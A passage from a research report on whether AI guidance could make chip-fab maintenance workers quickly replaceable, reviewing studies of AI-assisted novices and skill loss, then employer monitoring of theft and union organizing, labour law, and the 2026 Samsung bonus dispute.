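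The assistant also helped with unfamiliar problems. It shortened chats by 14 percent when the problem was moderately rare, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems and 11 percent for the rarest. Its training data included many examples of moderately rare problems that most agents had seldom handled. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. A repair system trained on pooled recordings would probably behave similarly.

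But a support agent can finish the job by pasting the right answer into the chat, while a technician who knows the right answer still has to do the physical work. The company also didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, although the researchers allowed for differences between agents.

Speed can also be a misleading measure of performance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI help shortened support chats and raised customers' ratings. But it disrupted the best agents' work, and just as many customers came back within three days. The equivalent in a fab would be an etching machine that passes its checks after a repair but breaks down again within days. An employer that only timed repairs could easily decide that its guided novices were ready to replace the experts.

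*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that less experienced people also gained most from AI help in consulting, legal questions and writing. One exception was a trial with small business owners in Kenya, where AI advice improved the results of the stronger businesses and worsened those of the weaker ones. Perhaps the owners of the weaker businesses couldn't tell which advice to ignore, the danger Autor sees in giving expert tools to people without foundational training. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that randomized trials often lack realism because they take place in controlled, artificial settings.

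### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial in a biology laboratory came closer to maintenance, because the participants had to make physical equipment work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both ordinary internet sources and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from three leading companies. The other 76 could use only the internet sources.

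Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no protocols and, apart from safety training, no instruction in using the equipment. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

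Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) finished the core sequence of three tasks. The groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either. The AI group came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

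With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

The participants' chat logs help explain the result. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For copying DNA, they had to recommend particular sequences and materials, and they often got these wrong. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the others but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That might be because a video shows how to move your hands, although 60 percent of the AI users uploaded images for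 the models to examine.

The participants had only a chatbot on a laptop, while a fab could also give its novices recorded procedures and live correction. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might choose the right materials more often. But a failed attempt in the trial mostly wasted time, whereas a novice in a fab can do expensive damage by contaminating a vacuum chamber or misrouting a gas line.

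The estimate gives only a rough replacement time. If novices repeat a job until it works, the time they need falls in proportion to the rise in their success rate. A 1.42-fold improvement would then cut the replacement time from 180 days to 127, and leverage from $9 billion to about $6.3 billion. At the two ends of the interval, the replacement time would be 69 days and 243 days. This calculation treats the estimate as an improvement in the success rate per attempt, although the trial counted who succeeded within eight weeks. It also assumes that nothing else delays the replacements.

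### Guidance for people who repair machines

Much of the research on guiding industrial workers uses augmented reality, which lays instructions over the worker's view of the equipment. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence for augmented reality in assembly and maintenance. In several controlled studies, workers using it finished sooner and made fewer errors than with instructions on paper or an ordinary screen. Training with it improved performance by about 0.6 standard deviations, enough for an average trainee to do better than about 73 percent of people trained conventionally. The effect varied between studies, and trainees improved more at carrying out procedures than at knowing facts.

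These results suggest that good, well-timed instructions help people do physical work. They don't settle how close a novice gets to an expert, because the studies usually compare one set of instructions with another rather than novices with experts.

Developers have begun to connect headsets to language models. *Bridging Industrial Expertise and XR with LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that lets technicians consult equipment manuals and troubleshooting guides hands-free, but it was still in early testing. Vixxo, promoting its own voice assistant in *AI in the Field* (2026), claims that technicians who use it finish jobs 10 to 15 percent sooner on equipment such as walk-in coolers, espresso machines and fryers.

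Even if Vixxo is right, a trained technician who finishes a repair 15 percent sooner is no easier to replace, because replacement time depends on whether someone else can do the repair at all. The same problem affects FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, an American data series that covers installation, maintenance and repair workers. It comes from a survey in which people already in their jobs who used generative AI estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it.

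Few trials with technicians in fabs or data centers have been published. Companies may have run trials and kept the results private, since they have little reason to tell competitors, or their own staff, how quickly a novice can take over. The best-known experiment in the chip industry tested engineers developing a process, not technicians repairing a machine. Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, published it in *Nature* in 2023.

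Researchers built a simulated etching process as a game. Players adjusted the machine's settings to produce a hole of the right shape in a wafer, and paid for each test as they would in a real fab. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms, which started with no knowledge of the process, rarely did it for less. Because engineers were better at finding a promising range of settings and algorithms at the final tuning, the researchers had an expert start and an algorithm finish. The best combination cost about half as much as the expert alone.

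In that experiment, the algorithm reduced how much of the expert's time a company needed, but the company still needed an expert at the start. The same might be true of diagnosis, where the hardest part is often knowing which system to suspect. But the algorithms of 2023 had to learn about etching from a handful of tests, whereas a language model has been trained on textbooks and can be given the machine's manuals, so it would be risky to assume that a current system would still need an expert to get started.

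More recent work has moved toward diagnosis. *SemiFA* (2026) presents what it describes as the first known system to use LLM agents to write reports on why chips failed. The system reads alarms and sensor data from the machines through a communication standard that every major equipment maker supports. A remote diagnosis service could use the same standard to cover machines from many manufacturers. *SemiFA* also suggests that the secrecy of fab data has held back such research.

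*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes software for gas-turbine repair that automates the conventional engineering process and advises experts on defects that the standard reference document doesn't define. The paper tested the software's performance. The software would make an engineer who handles ordinary defects easier to replace, but it still relies on experts for unusual ones, which is roughly what defenders of tacit expertise predict.

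### What people learn and forget

Guidance could also change workers' own skills. If novices learn from it, they can eventually replace experienced technicians without relying on it. Experienced technicians could forget skills they no longer practice, which would make them easier to replace even if novices had not improved.

In the customer-support study, the AI assistant occasionally failed for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for one month showed little improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had different problems from usual. The lasting gains appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

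Shen and Tamkin found a less encouraging result when they tested 52 software developers, most of them with at least four years' experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. That group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 17 percent lower, or two grade points, when everyone was tested afterward, without AI help, on a quiz about the library.

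Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65 and 86 percent, depending on their approach. Those who let it write their code or fix their errors averaged between 24 and 39 percent. Each approach had only a few users, and people chose their own. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

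The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. One compared support agents with their own earlier performance, and the other compared developers who used AI with people who had learned without it. Someone can learn a fair amount from guidance and still learn less than they would have by struggling through the job. Some learning may be enough for an employer that needs substitutes within a month, but relying on guidance would be a poor way to train the next generation of experts.

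The best evidence on how AI affects skills people already have comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot these growths. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

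If AI caused that drop, experts can lose skill within a few months, but the study had no comparison group, and the patients may have changed. A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they lost it, a difference small enough to be chance.

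The seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent while they had it, and 36.3 percent afterward. After accounting for chance and differences between doctors, the researchers could not detect a lasting improvement. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller retrospective study of six doctors, reports that those who had trained with AI did better examinations later. The medical results are too mixed to support a confident forecast of skill loss.

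Experts may also notice a change that performance figures miss. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a hospital system that used AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15 percent faster and the staff grew more confident, but after a few months some began to worry. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. This evidence comes from interviews and observations, not a test of skill.

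Spotting a growth on a screen is more like reading a machine's logs than replacing a seal, so the evidence from bowel examinations is more relevant to technicians' skill at diagnosing faults than to their manual skill.

### When an employer keeps people in practice

The skill loss that weakens maintainers' leverage also leaves the employer with nobody to take over when the AI system fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an employer that has to weigh these failures against the cost of keeping people in practice.

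The model measures output on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI system produces α when it works and fails with probability π. A worker alone produces s, which is less than α. The employer chooses h, the worker's involvement, from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1. Involving the worker lowers output while the AI works, because the worker is worse at the job. If the employer leaves the worker out, expected output is

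(1 − π)α + πs

and the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails. From one period to the next, that skill changes by

(1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

where γ is how fast skill fades when the AI does the work and φ is how fast practice builds it. Skill stays level when the part in square brackets is zero, which means

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Suppose α is 0.9, the worker's skill s is 0.6 and the AI fails 10 percent of the time, with φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, as in one of the paper's examples. With no involvement, the worker's skill drops to about 0.52 in one period. Keeping it at 0.6 takes 86 percent involvement. If the AI fails only 2 percent of the time, it takes 97 percent, because the worker gets less practice from failures.

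Meanwhile, the employer has less reason to pay for that practice. If the AI fails 10 percent of the time, the lost 0.08 of skill reduces output in the next period by only 0.008. If it fails 2 percent of the time, the reduction is about 0.002. Singh and colleagues show that an employer whose workers can't leave will involve them less as it expects the AI to become more reliable. It will also let the better workers' skills decline and concentrate practice on the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to an adequate level.

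This result is different when workers can switch jobs. They prefer employers that build their skills, so a firm that can't compete on pay may offer practice instead, and may offer the most to its best workers. A technician with several fabs nearby could benefit from this, but one at a remote data center probably couldn't.

The model fits a job made up of many small tasks better than it fits a plant with bottleneck tasks. Suppose AI guidance fails for ten days a year, and on those days an unpracticed crew loses half the plant's output while a practiced crew loses none. In the running example, that loss is $50 million a day, so practice is worth $500 million a year even though the AI works more than 97 percent of the time. An employer facing losses like that has good reason to keep people in practice.

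Singh and colleagues don't consider strikes, which complicate the employer's choice because the workers it keeps practiced could also walk out. It could instead pay for engineers at headquarters or the equipment maker's staff to practice. Without such a reserve, a strike is more dangerous if the guidance might fail during it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the guidance fails and replacement again takes 180 days instead of 30, the expected replacement time is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 180, or 45 days, and leverage rises from $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion.

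That calculation assumes the strikers can still do the work without AI. If they can't, bringing them back won't restart the plant, and the employer has little reason to make them an offer. The employer would depend instead on whoever can get the AI system running again. If one supplier serves many plants, a single failure could leave all of them looking for the same few people who still know how to make repairs without AI.

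## What workplace monitoring has detected, deterred and missed

In the running example, monitoring cuts the chance of a joint action starting (p) from 0.5 to 0.1, but nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. Researchers have mostly studied whether monitoring makes individual employees work harder or steal less. The evidence on leaks and sabotage comes from a few legal cases, and the evidence on organizing comes largely from workers' accounts, leaked documents and labor-board records. Software can detect a waiter pocketing cash far more easily than a technician who is about to suggest a walkout, so success against theft is weak evidence of how monitoring affects strikes.

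### Theft and effort

The clearest field evidence comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), which followed 392 American restaurants in five chains as they installed software that searched sales records for theft by servers. The software sent managers a weekly list of the most blatant cases. The vendor's team installed it on its own schedule, regardless of how much theft each restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it.

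Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The effect grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by much more in dollars, about $2,975 a week or 7 percent. Either servers worked harder at selling to make up for the money they no longer stole, or the software also stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't identify. Nearly all of the improvement came from existing servers changing their behavior. Servers who had stolen before became more likely to leave, but they rarely left in the two weeks after a report, which suggests that managers weren't firing them.

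This is strong evidence that monitoring can deter misconduct without many dismissals. But the software listed only cases so obvious that a server couldn't explain them away, which probably kept false alarms down but also meant missing a lot. Even the blatant misconduct seems to have continued at about $60 a week in the third month.

If monitoring reduced joint action by the same 22 percent, the chance of it starting would fall from 0.5 to 0.39. With a replacement time of 30 days, leverage would drop from $1.5 billion to about $1.2 billion, a much smaller drop than in the example, where it fell to $0.3 billion. Strikes may respond quite differently from theft, because a would-be striker has to guess what everyone else will do, while a restaurant server decides alone whether to steal.

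Trucking companies began putting computers in their trucks in the 1980s. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard (2004) compared truck ownership in 1987 and 1992 and found that adopting the computers led companies to rely less on drivers who owned their trucks. Drivers have a reason to treat their own trucks gently. Once computers recorded how trucks were driven, companies could put employees in company trucks and check whether they drove them carefully. Hubbard (2003) also estimated that in 1997 the more advanced computers raised capacity use by 13 percent in the trucks that had them. Much of that gain came from dispatchers who knew where the trucks were and could find loads for them, so it is weak evidence of whether drivers worked harder.

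Karen Levy, a sociologist who spent years interviewing truckers, found that live data from the computers also let dispatchers dispute what drivers told them about traffic, weather or how long a delivery took. Dispatchers had previously depended on the driver's word. Maintainers would probably lose less of this advantage than truckers did, because a pause in a repair is harder to interpret than a truck's position.

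Across many kinds of work, monitoring hardly changes performance on average. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples, covering about 23,000 people, and found a correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance, along with slightly more stress among monitored workers. The restaurants may have done better because their software checked for one clearly defined kind of misconduct that cost money, whereas good repair work is harder to define.

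### When monitoring makes things worse

Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese factory that assembled mobile phones on an open floor, where managers could see every line. Students he had placed there as ordinary workers saw their colleagues use faster methods, then return to the official one when a manager came near. When the factory hung curtains around some of the lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent. Managers could still count the finished phones but could no longer see how people worked behind the curtains.

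Maintainers might react to cameras in the same way. If every departure from the procedure triggers a review, a technician may stick to the procedure even when he knows a quicker fix. This resembles the slowdowns Crozier saw among French public employees who obeyed every rule. The employer's recordings would also become less useful, because software that learns to guide novices needs recordings of what experts really do, and experts who feel watched may follow only the official procedure.

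Monitoring can also lead people to break more rules. Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored workers were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor troublesome workplaces more, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 people tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were being monitored cheated more. The researchers think people who feel watched take less responsibility for their conduct. They also found that the effect was smaller when workers believed their employer treated them fairly.

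This was cheating in a short online task, with far less at stake than a job. The stakes are higher in trucking, where American regulators made electronic logs of driving hours compulsory from December 2017. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents didn't fall, and inspectors cited drivers at small companies more often for unsafe driving such as speeding.

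### Leaks and sabotage

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people on suspicion of stealing trade secrets from TSMC. Fortune (2025) reported that one was a former employee of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and that the company had dismissed an employee at its Taipei unit over the case. TSMC said in a statement that routine monitoring had found unauthorized activity, but didn't say what the monitoring had flagged or whether AI was involved.

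The court reached its verdict in April 2026. According to WOKV, the judge believed that Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, had used his relationships with former colleagues to obtain secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. He photographed and copied the material to help his new employer improve its bids to supply TSMC, and his main motive was to do better in his job. Taiwan News reported that the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years, and a Tokyo Electron employee to a suspended ten-month term. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million but suspended the fine for three years.

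TSMC's monitoring detected the leak, and the outcome will probably deter other engineers. But prosecutors dated Chen's requests from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, so the monitoring may have missed the leak for well over a year. Late detection is still useful with a leak, because the company can dismiss the people involved and stop a competitor from using the material. It doesn't help with a walkout, which the company would notice without monitoring, so monitoring can lower p only if it finds people while they are still discussing one.

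None of the studies described here tested whether AI can detect sabotage by maintainers, but an older case shows why it might be difficult. In early 2000, a man interfered with the control system for sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, in the Australian state of Queensland. He had worked for the contractor that installed the system, and the local council had since turned him down for a job. Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss (2008) describe how staff at first mistook the pump malfunctions for ordinary problems with a newly installed system. By the time the police caught him, hundreds of thousands of liters of raw sewage had spilled into parks and rivers.

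Equipment often breaks, so a deliberate fault can pass for an ordinary one until someone notices a pattern. An AI system with data on thousands of ordinary faults might detect the pattern sooner. Companies that have caught a saboteur this way have little reason to publicize it, so the lack of published tests doesn't show that the systems fail.

### Finding organizers

Companies have tried to predict which workplaces are likely to unionize and to identify the people involved. The best-known prediction tool is a map that Amazon's grocery chain, Whole Foods, used to rank its stores by their risk of unionizing, according to leaked documents from 2020. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a white paper from two American advocacy groups, reports that the map used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to human resources, safety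 violations and distance to a union office. Managers can use a map like this to pick out a store before anyone there has started to organize, but they can't use it to identify which workers to watch. Nobody outside the company knows how often the map was right.

In 2021, according to Frerick and colleagues, IRI Consultants collected details of hospital employees' finances, families, temperament and union activity and used them to estimate how likely each employee was to organize or vote for a union. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of union campaigns at three American employers, cites labor-board documents showing that Starbucks's media department tracked who liked, shared and commented on posts about the union. Those workers had already shown their support in public, so they were easy to identify.

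Newer cases are mostly accusations so far. Frerick and colleagues list two from 2026. Employees dismissed by the video-game company Rockstar Games accuse it of infiltrating their private chat groups to follow a union drive, and the union at the *New York Times* accuses the newspaper of secretly using AI to monitor its members' performance. Infiltration, the method alleged at Rockstar, is an old one.

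In surveys that Frerick and colleagues cite, union organizers reported electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. These figures leave out campaigns that ended before an election, including any that employers stopped by detecting them early. They also don't include how many people the software wrongly flagged. Without that number, it isn't possible to check whether employers face the problem in the earlier example, where 18 correct flags came with 200 wrong ones.

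### Discouraging workers and winning votes

In *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), sociologist Teke Wiggin examines the campaign surrounding a 2021 union vote at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Wiggin drew on dozens of worker interviews and on records from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections. Boguslaw (2025) describes the study's results in a news report.

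Amazon already used devices to direct warehouse workers and track their speed. During the union campaign, it also used the devices to send anti-union messages and ask questions that workers believed were meant to gauge their sympathies. At compulsory meetings, staff scanned the workers and checked their efficiency and disciplinary records. Outside the warehouse, Amazon ran a program that monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and planned strikes. Some workers told Wiggin that the company had fired people for posts about working conditions.

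Amazon also temporarily relaxed its quotas, stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them, and brought in human-resources managers to deal with complaints that software had been handling. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting." These were concessions, so the workers had some leverage before they voted. But managers can raise the quotas in the software again after the election, so Amazon gave up little by relaxing them.

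Amazon workers rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738, out of 5,867 who were eligible. Boguslaw writes that this proves the surveillance was highly effective, but one vote can't prove that, because Amazon was also sending messages, holding meetings and easing quotas, and there was no similar warehouse without monitoring for comparison. The labor board found that Amazon had interfered illegally and ordered another election. In that election, held in 2022 with the cameras and tracking devices presumably still in place, the union lost by only 993 to 875, with enough disputed ballots to change the result.

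The day after the 2022 count in Bessemer, a count at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, showed that workers had voted 2,654 to 2,131 to unionize. Amazon had dismissed Chris Smalls, one of the union's leaders, in 2020 after he organized a walkout over Covid precautions. The company said he had broken quarantine rules. In Granovetter's model, removing an early mover can stop everyone who would have followed. But Smalls kept organizing from outside the building, and his dismissal gave the campaign a well-known leader and a grievance.

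Starbucks looks like a larger success for organizers, with about 550 unionized stores by the time Reiber and colleagues wrote, but it is a poor example of organizing under heavy monitoring. Reiber and colleagues found no reports of constant electronic surveillance of Starbucks staff at work, and they cite an article that attributes some of the campaign's success to this lack of surveillance. By contrast, very few Amazon sites have ever held a union election. This difference fits the idea that monitoring discourages people early, but the two companies differ in many other ways. A Starbucks store has a small crew who know each other well, while an Amazon warehouse has thousands of workers and high turnover.

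Discouragement is the hardest of these effects to measure, because a campaign that workers abandon early leaves researchers nothing to count. The evidence comes from workers' accounts. Some Amazon workers said that managers used the company's tracking systems to identify suspected organizers and move them apart to stop them talking to colleagues. Managers would find it harder to separate maintenance workers whose repairs take two people. Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements, and their lead author helped to organize one of the campaigns, so their cases are better evidence of which tactics employers have used than of how often they used them or how well they worked.

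Monitoring can cause the discontent it is meant to detect. Wiggin found that stress from the tracking systems led Bessemer workers to gather in online groups, which Amazon then monitored. A company might find this useful because it makes organizing visible, but more of its workers would have a reason to organize than before.

### What a vote is worth

A union can win an election and still get nothing from the employer. More than four years after the Staten Island vote, the union had no contract there. The labor board ordered Amazon to negotiate in April 2026, and *Amazon Union Pans Co.'s Case In 5th Circ. Election Challenge* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Amazon was fighting the order in a federal appeals court that October. In June 2026, a judge also ordered Amazon to bargain with workers at a San Francisco warehouse, after a majority of them had signed union cards. FreightWaves' *Teamsters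 claim victory over Amazon at NLRB, next step likely more challenging* quotes the company as confident that a court will overrule the judge. *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters* (Dent, 2026) mentions a union victory at a Whole Foods in Philadelphia that hadn't led to bargaining either. If the company's risk map was still in use by then, it didn't prevent the Whole Foods vote.

Monitoring failed to prevent a strike by thousands of workers at eight Amazon sites before Christmas in 2024, but Amazon didn't need to prevent it. The company said it could shift orders to other locations, and it can hold out partly because strikes at a few sites cost it little. Its warehouses are like an operator's duplicate data centers, where a stoppage at one site causes a small daily loss.

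Graduate students at Boston University did better, striking and eventually winning a first contract even though the university paid only those who confirmed online each week that they had worked. The form gave the university a weekly list of strikers in every department. Reiber and colleagues point out that a computer can't sympathize with a striker and forget to report him. Yet knowing exactly who was striking didn't end the strike. The university had few ways to use the information because it couldn't easily dismiss its own doctoral students.

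The university also had an advantage because striking instructors had stored their teaching materials, grades and attendance records in its course software. It locked some instructors out. Reiber and colleagues couldn't confirm the details but are confident that replacements used this material to take over courses. During a strike, an employer still has whatever workers have already put into systems it controls, and under the plan to record maintainers at work, that would include a dozen technicians' recorded repairs.

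The Amazon and Boston University cases fit the argument that monitoring is more effective when workers can be replaced quickly. Amazon can hire and train a warehouse worker within days, so it can readily act on a suspicion. Today's maintenance workers are more like the Boston University students, because their employers need them back. If AI guidance cut the time needed to replace them to a few weeks, Amazon's record would become a better guide to what they could expect.

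### The law in late 2026

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers in the US when they act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers two technicians who compare their wages, for example. It doesn't protect supervisors, which could exclude some of the senior people who would be hardest to replace. The labor board treats surveillance as illegal if it is out of the ordinary and would tend to discourage workers from acting together. In past cases, managers broke the law by watching workers through binoculars or by starting to sit with them at breaks during an organizing campaign. An employer can also break the law by giving the impression of surveillance when there is none.

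However, employers may generally continue monitoring that began before any organizing, as Frerick and colleagues explain, provided they don't then aim it at organizers. This favors employers who monitor early and thoroughly. A fab that has recorded every repair for years to train novices has a stronger legal position than one that buys cameras after hearing about a union meeting. Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, argues that the law is wrong on this point, because constant electronic monitoring discourages organizing at least as much as a manager searching emails for signs of a union, which is clearly illegal.

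In October 2022 the labor board's chief lawyer proposed treating monitoring as illegal if it interfered with workers' rights, unless the employer showed a business need that less intrusive methods wouldn't meet. The board never adopted the proposal, and the lawyer's office withdrew it in February 2025, after the change of president.

A worker who thinks monitoring led to his dismissal has to show that the employer knew about his organizing and dismissed him partly out of hostility to it. The employer can still win by showing that it would have dismissed him anyway, and a system that logs every late start and skipped step gives it many possible reasons. Federal law doesn't require employers to tell workers what they monitor. The federal wiretapping law restricts secret recording of conversations, but it doesn't cover silent video, and employers can largely avoid its restrictions by getting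 workers' consent.

State laws fill a few of the gaps. California's privacy law lets workers find out what data an employer holds about them and limits collection to what is reasonably necessary, though Frerick and colleagues object that workers can't sue to enforce it. In Illinois, people can sue a company that collects biometric data such as fingerprints without their consent. Two bills before Congress in 2026 would restrict monitoring nationally, and one would forbid using worker data to track union activity.

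The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data, and any monitoring must be necessary and proportionate. Regulators seldom accept consent as that basis, because employees who depend on their employer for income can't easily refuse. The regulation also gives special protection to data that reveals trade-union membership, so scoring individual employees on their likelihood of joining a union would be very hard to justify. In 2020 a German regulator fined the clothing chain H&M about €35 million for keeping detailed notes on the private lives of staff at a service center.

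The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. Employers will have to tell staff about these systems and assign someone to oversee them, but those duties don't yet apply. A separate directive forbids companies to use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise the right to organize or strike. Member states have to write it into national law by December 2026. It covers only people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, so a technician on a fab's payroll would rely on the general rules.

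## The 2026 Samsung dispute as a test in a largely automated chip plant

In spring 2026, workers at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, threatened an 18-day strike and won a ten-year bonus scheme without having to strike. Samsung's memory fabs are highly automated, so the dispute is a rare test of whether the people in such plants still have leverage. It is only a rough test for maintenance workers, because the union's members did many kinds of work, contractors do some of the equipment maintenance, and nobody seems to have published separate figures for maintenance staff.

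### A rival's bonus

Samsung had little experience of strikes. Its founder vowed never to allow a union, and the first one appeared only in the late 2010s, according to AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026). About 6,000 workers joined a strike in 2024.

In September 2025, workers at SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, won a deal that removed the cap on their bonuses and set aside 10 percent of annual operating profit for them. Liu and Seo report in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* that some became entitled to nearly 30 times their base salary. Samsung still capped bonuses at half of annual pay. Its largest union grew from about 6,300 members that September to more than 76,000 in April 2026, out of 130,000 employees in South Korea, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*.

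Formal talks began in December. The union wanted Samsung to scrap the cap, put 15 percent of operating profit into bonuses and make both changes permanent. Analysts forecast a profit of about 300 trillion won ($200 billion) for 2026, so the union's share would be about 45 trillion won. Samsung proposed 10 percent, according to the French technology site Clubic. Samsung also offered special rewards if it regained the top position in the industry, but it refused to abolish the cap permanently.

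On April 23 the union held a rally at the Pyeongtaek plant. Press.lv's *Сотрудники Samsung протестуют и грозят забастовкой* reports that the union estimated attendance at 40,000 and that the police gave no figure. Many of those who attended then stayed away from the night shift. The union threatened to strike from May 21 to June 7 if Samsung didn't give way.

### What one night shift measured

The well-known figures for lost output come from the union, which announced them the next day. They cover a single night shift, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and Samsung declined to comment on them. 김 gives the breakdown in *삼성전자 노조 결의대회에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감*. Foundry lines make chips for other companies.

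| Line | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| All foundry lines | 58.1% |
| Giheung S1 | 74.3% |
| Hwaseong S3 | 67.8% |
| Pyeongtaek S5 | 42.7% |
| All memory lines | 18.4% |
| Hwaseong line 15 | 33.1% |
| Pyeongtaek P2D | 24.6% |
| Pyeongtaek P1D | 23.1% |

The union measured how many wafers moved between machines, an internal indicator, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026). A wafer goes through many such moves before it becomes finished chips, and a move missed at night can be made the next day. Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*, which relays a Reuters report, says other shifts could make up part of the loss. Even if they made up none of it, a day's output would have fallen by only a third as much, about 19 percent on foundry lines and 6 percent on memory lines.

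TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expected even less disruption from the full strike. The day before the strike was due to start, the firm forecast in *ADATA Sees Samsung Strike Boosting Memory Prices* (2026) that output of DRAM and NAND, the two main kinds of memory chip, would stay largely at full capacity because wafer processing is highly automated. It expected any effect to fall mainly on Samsung's other chip businesses.

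TrendForce's forecast and the April figures can both be right, because a fab can lose wafer moves one night and catch up later. But the strike never happened, so the forecast was never tested. Analysts cited in Korean newspapers had expected a loss of 3 to 4 percent of DRAM and 2 to 3 percent of NAND. Two days before TrendForce's forecast, a court had ordered normal staffing for much of the work, so full output during the strike would have been weak evidence that the fabs could run without those workers.

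A single night is also too short to show how much a fab depends on repair. If 2 percent of the working machines stopped each day and nobody fixed them, less than 1 percent would be out of action after eight hours, but about 30 percent would be after 18 days. An engineer quoted in the Korean press similarly warned that machines would gradually drop out and disrupt the rest of the line. He thought poor equipment management alone could cut memory output by 10 to 20 percent.

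The view that automation strengthens the workers who remain is about the value of the output a stoppage destroys, so the smaller percentage loss on the more automated lines does not necessarily count against it. The memory lines lost 18.4% of their output and the foundry lines lost 58.1%, so the memory lines would have lost more money if their normal output was worth more than about 3.2 times as much. This is plausible, because DRAM prices had risen more than tenfold in a year.

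### The order to protect equipment and wafers

The union had planned for even the staff who run safety systems, such as those that prevent chemical leaks, to join the strike, to make it as disruptive as possible. Samsung asked the Suwon District Court on April 16 to forbid this and other tactics, and the court largely agreed on May 18.

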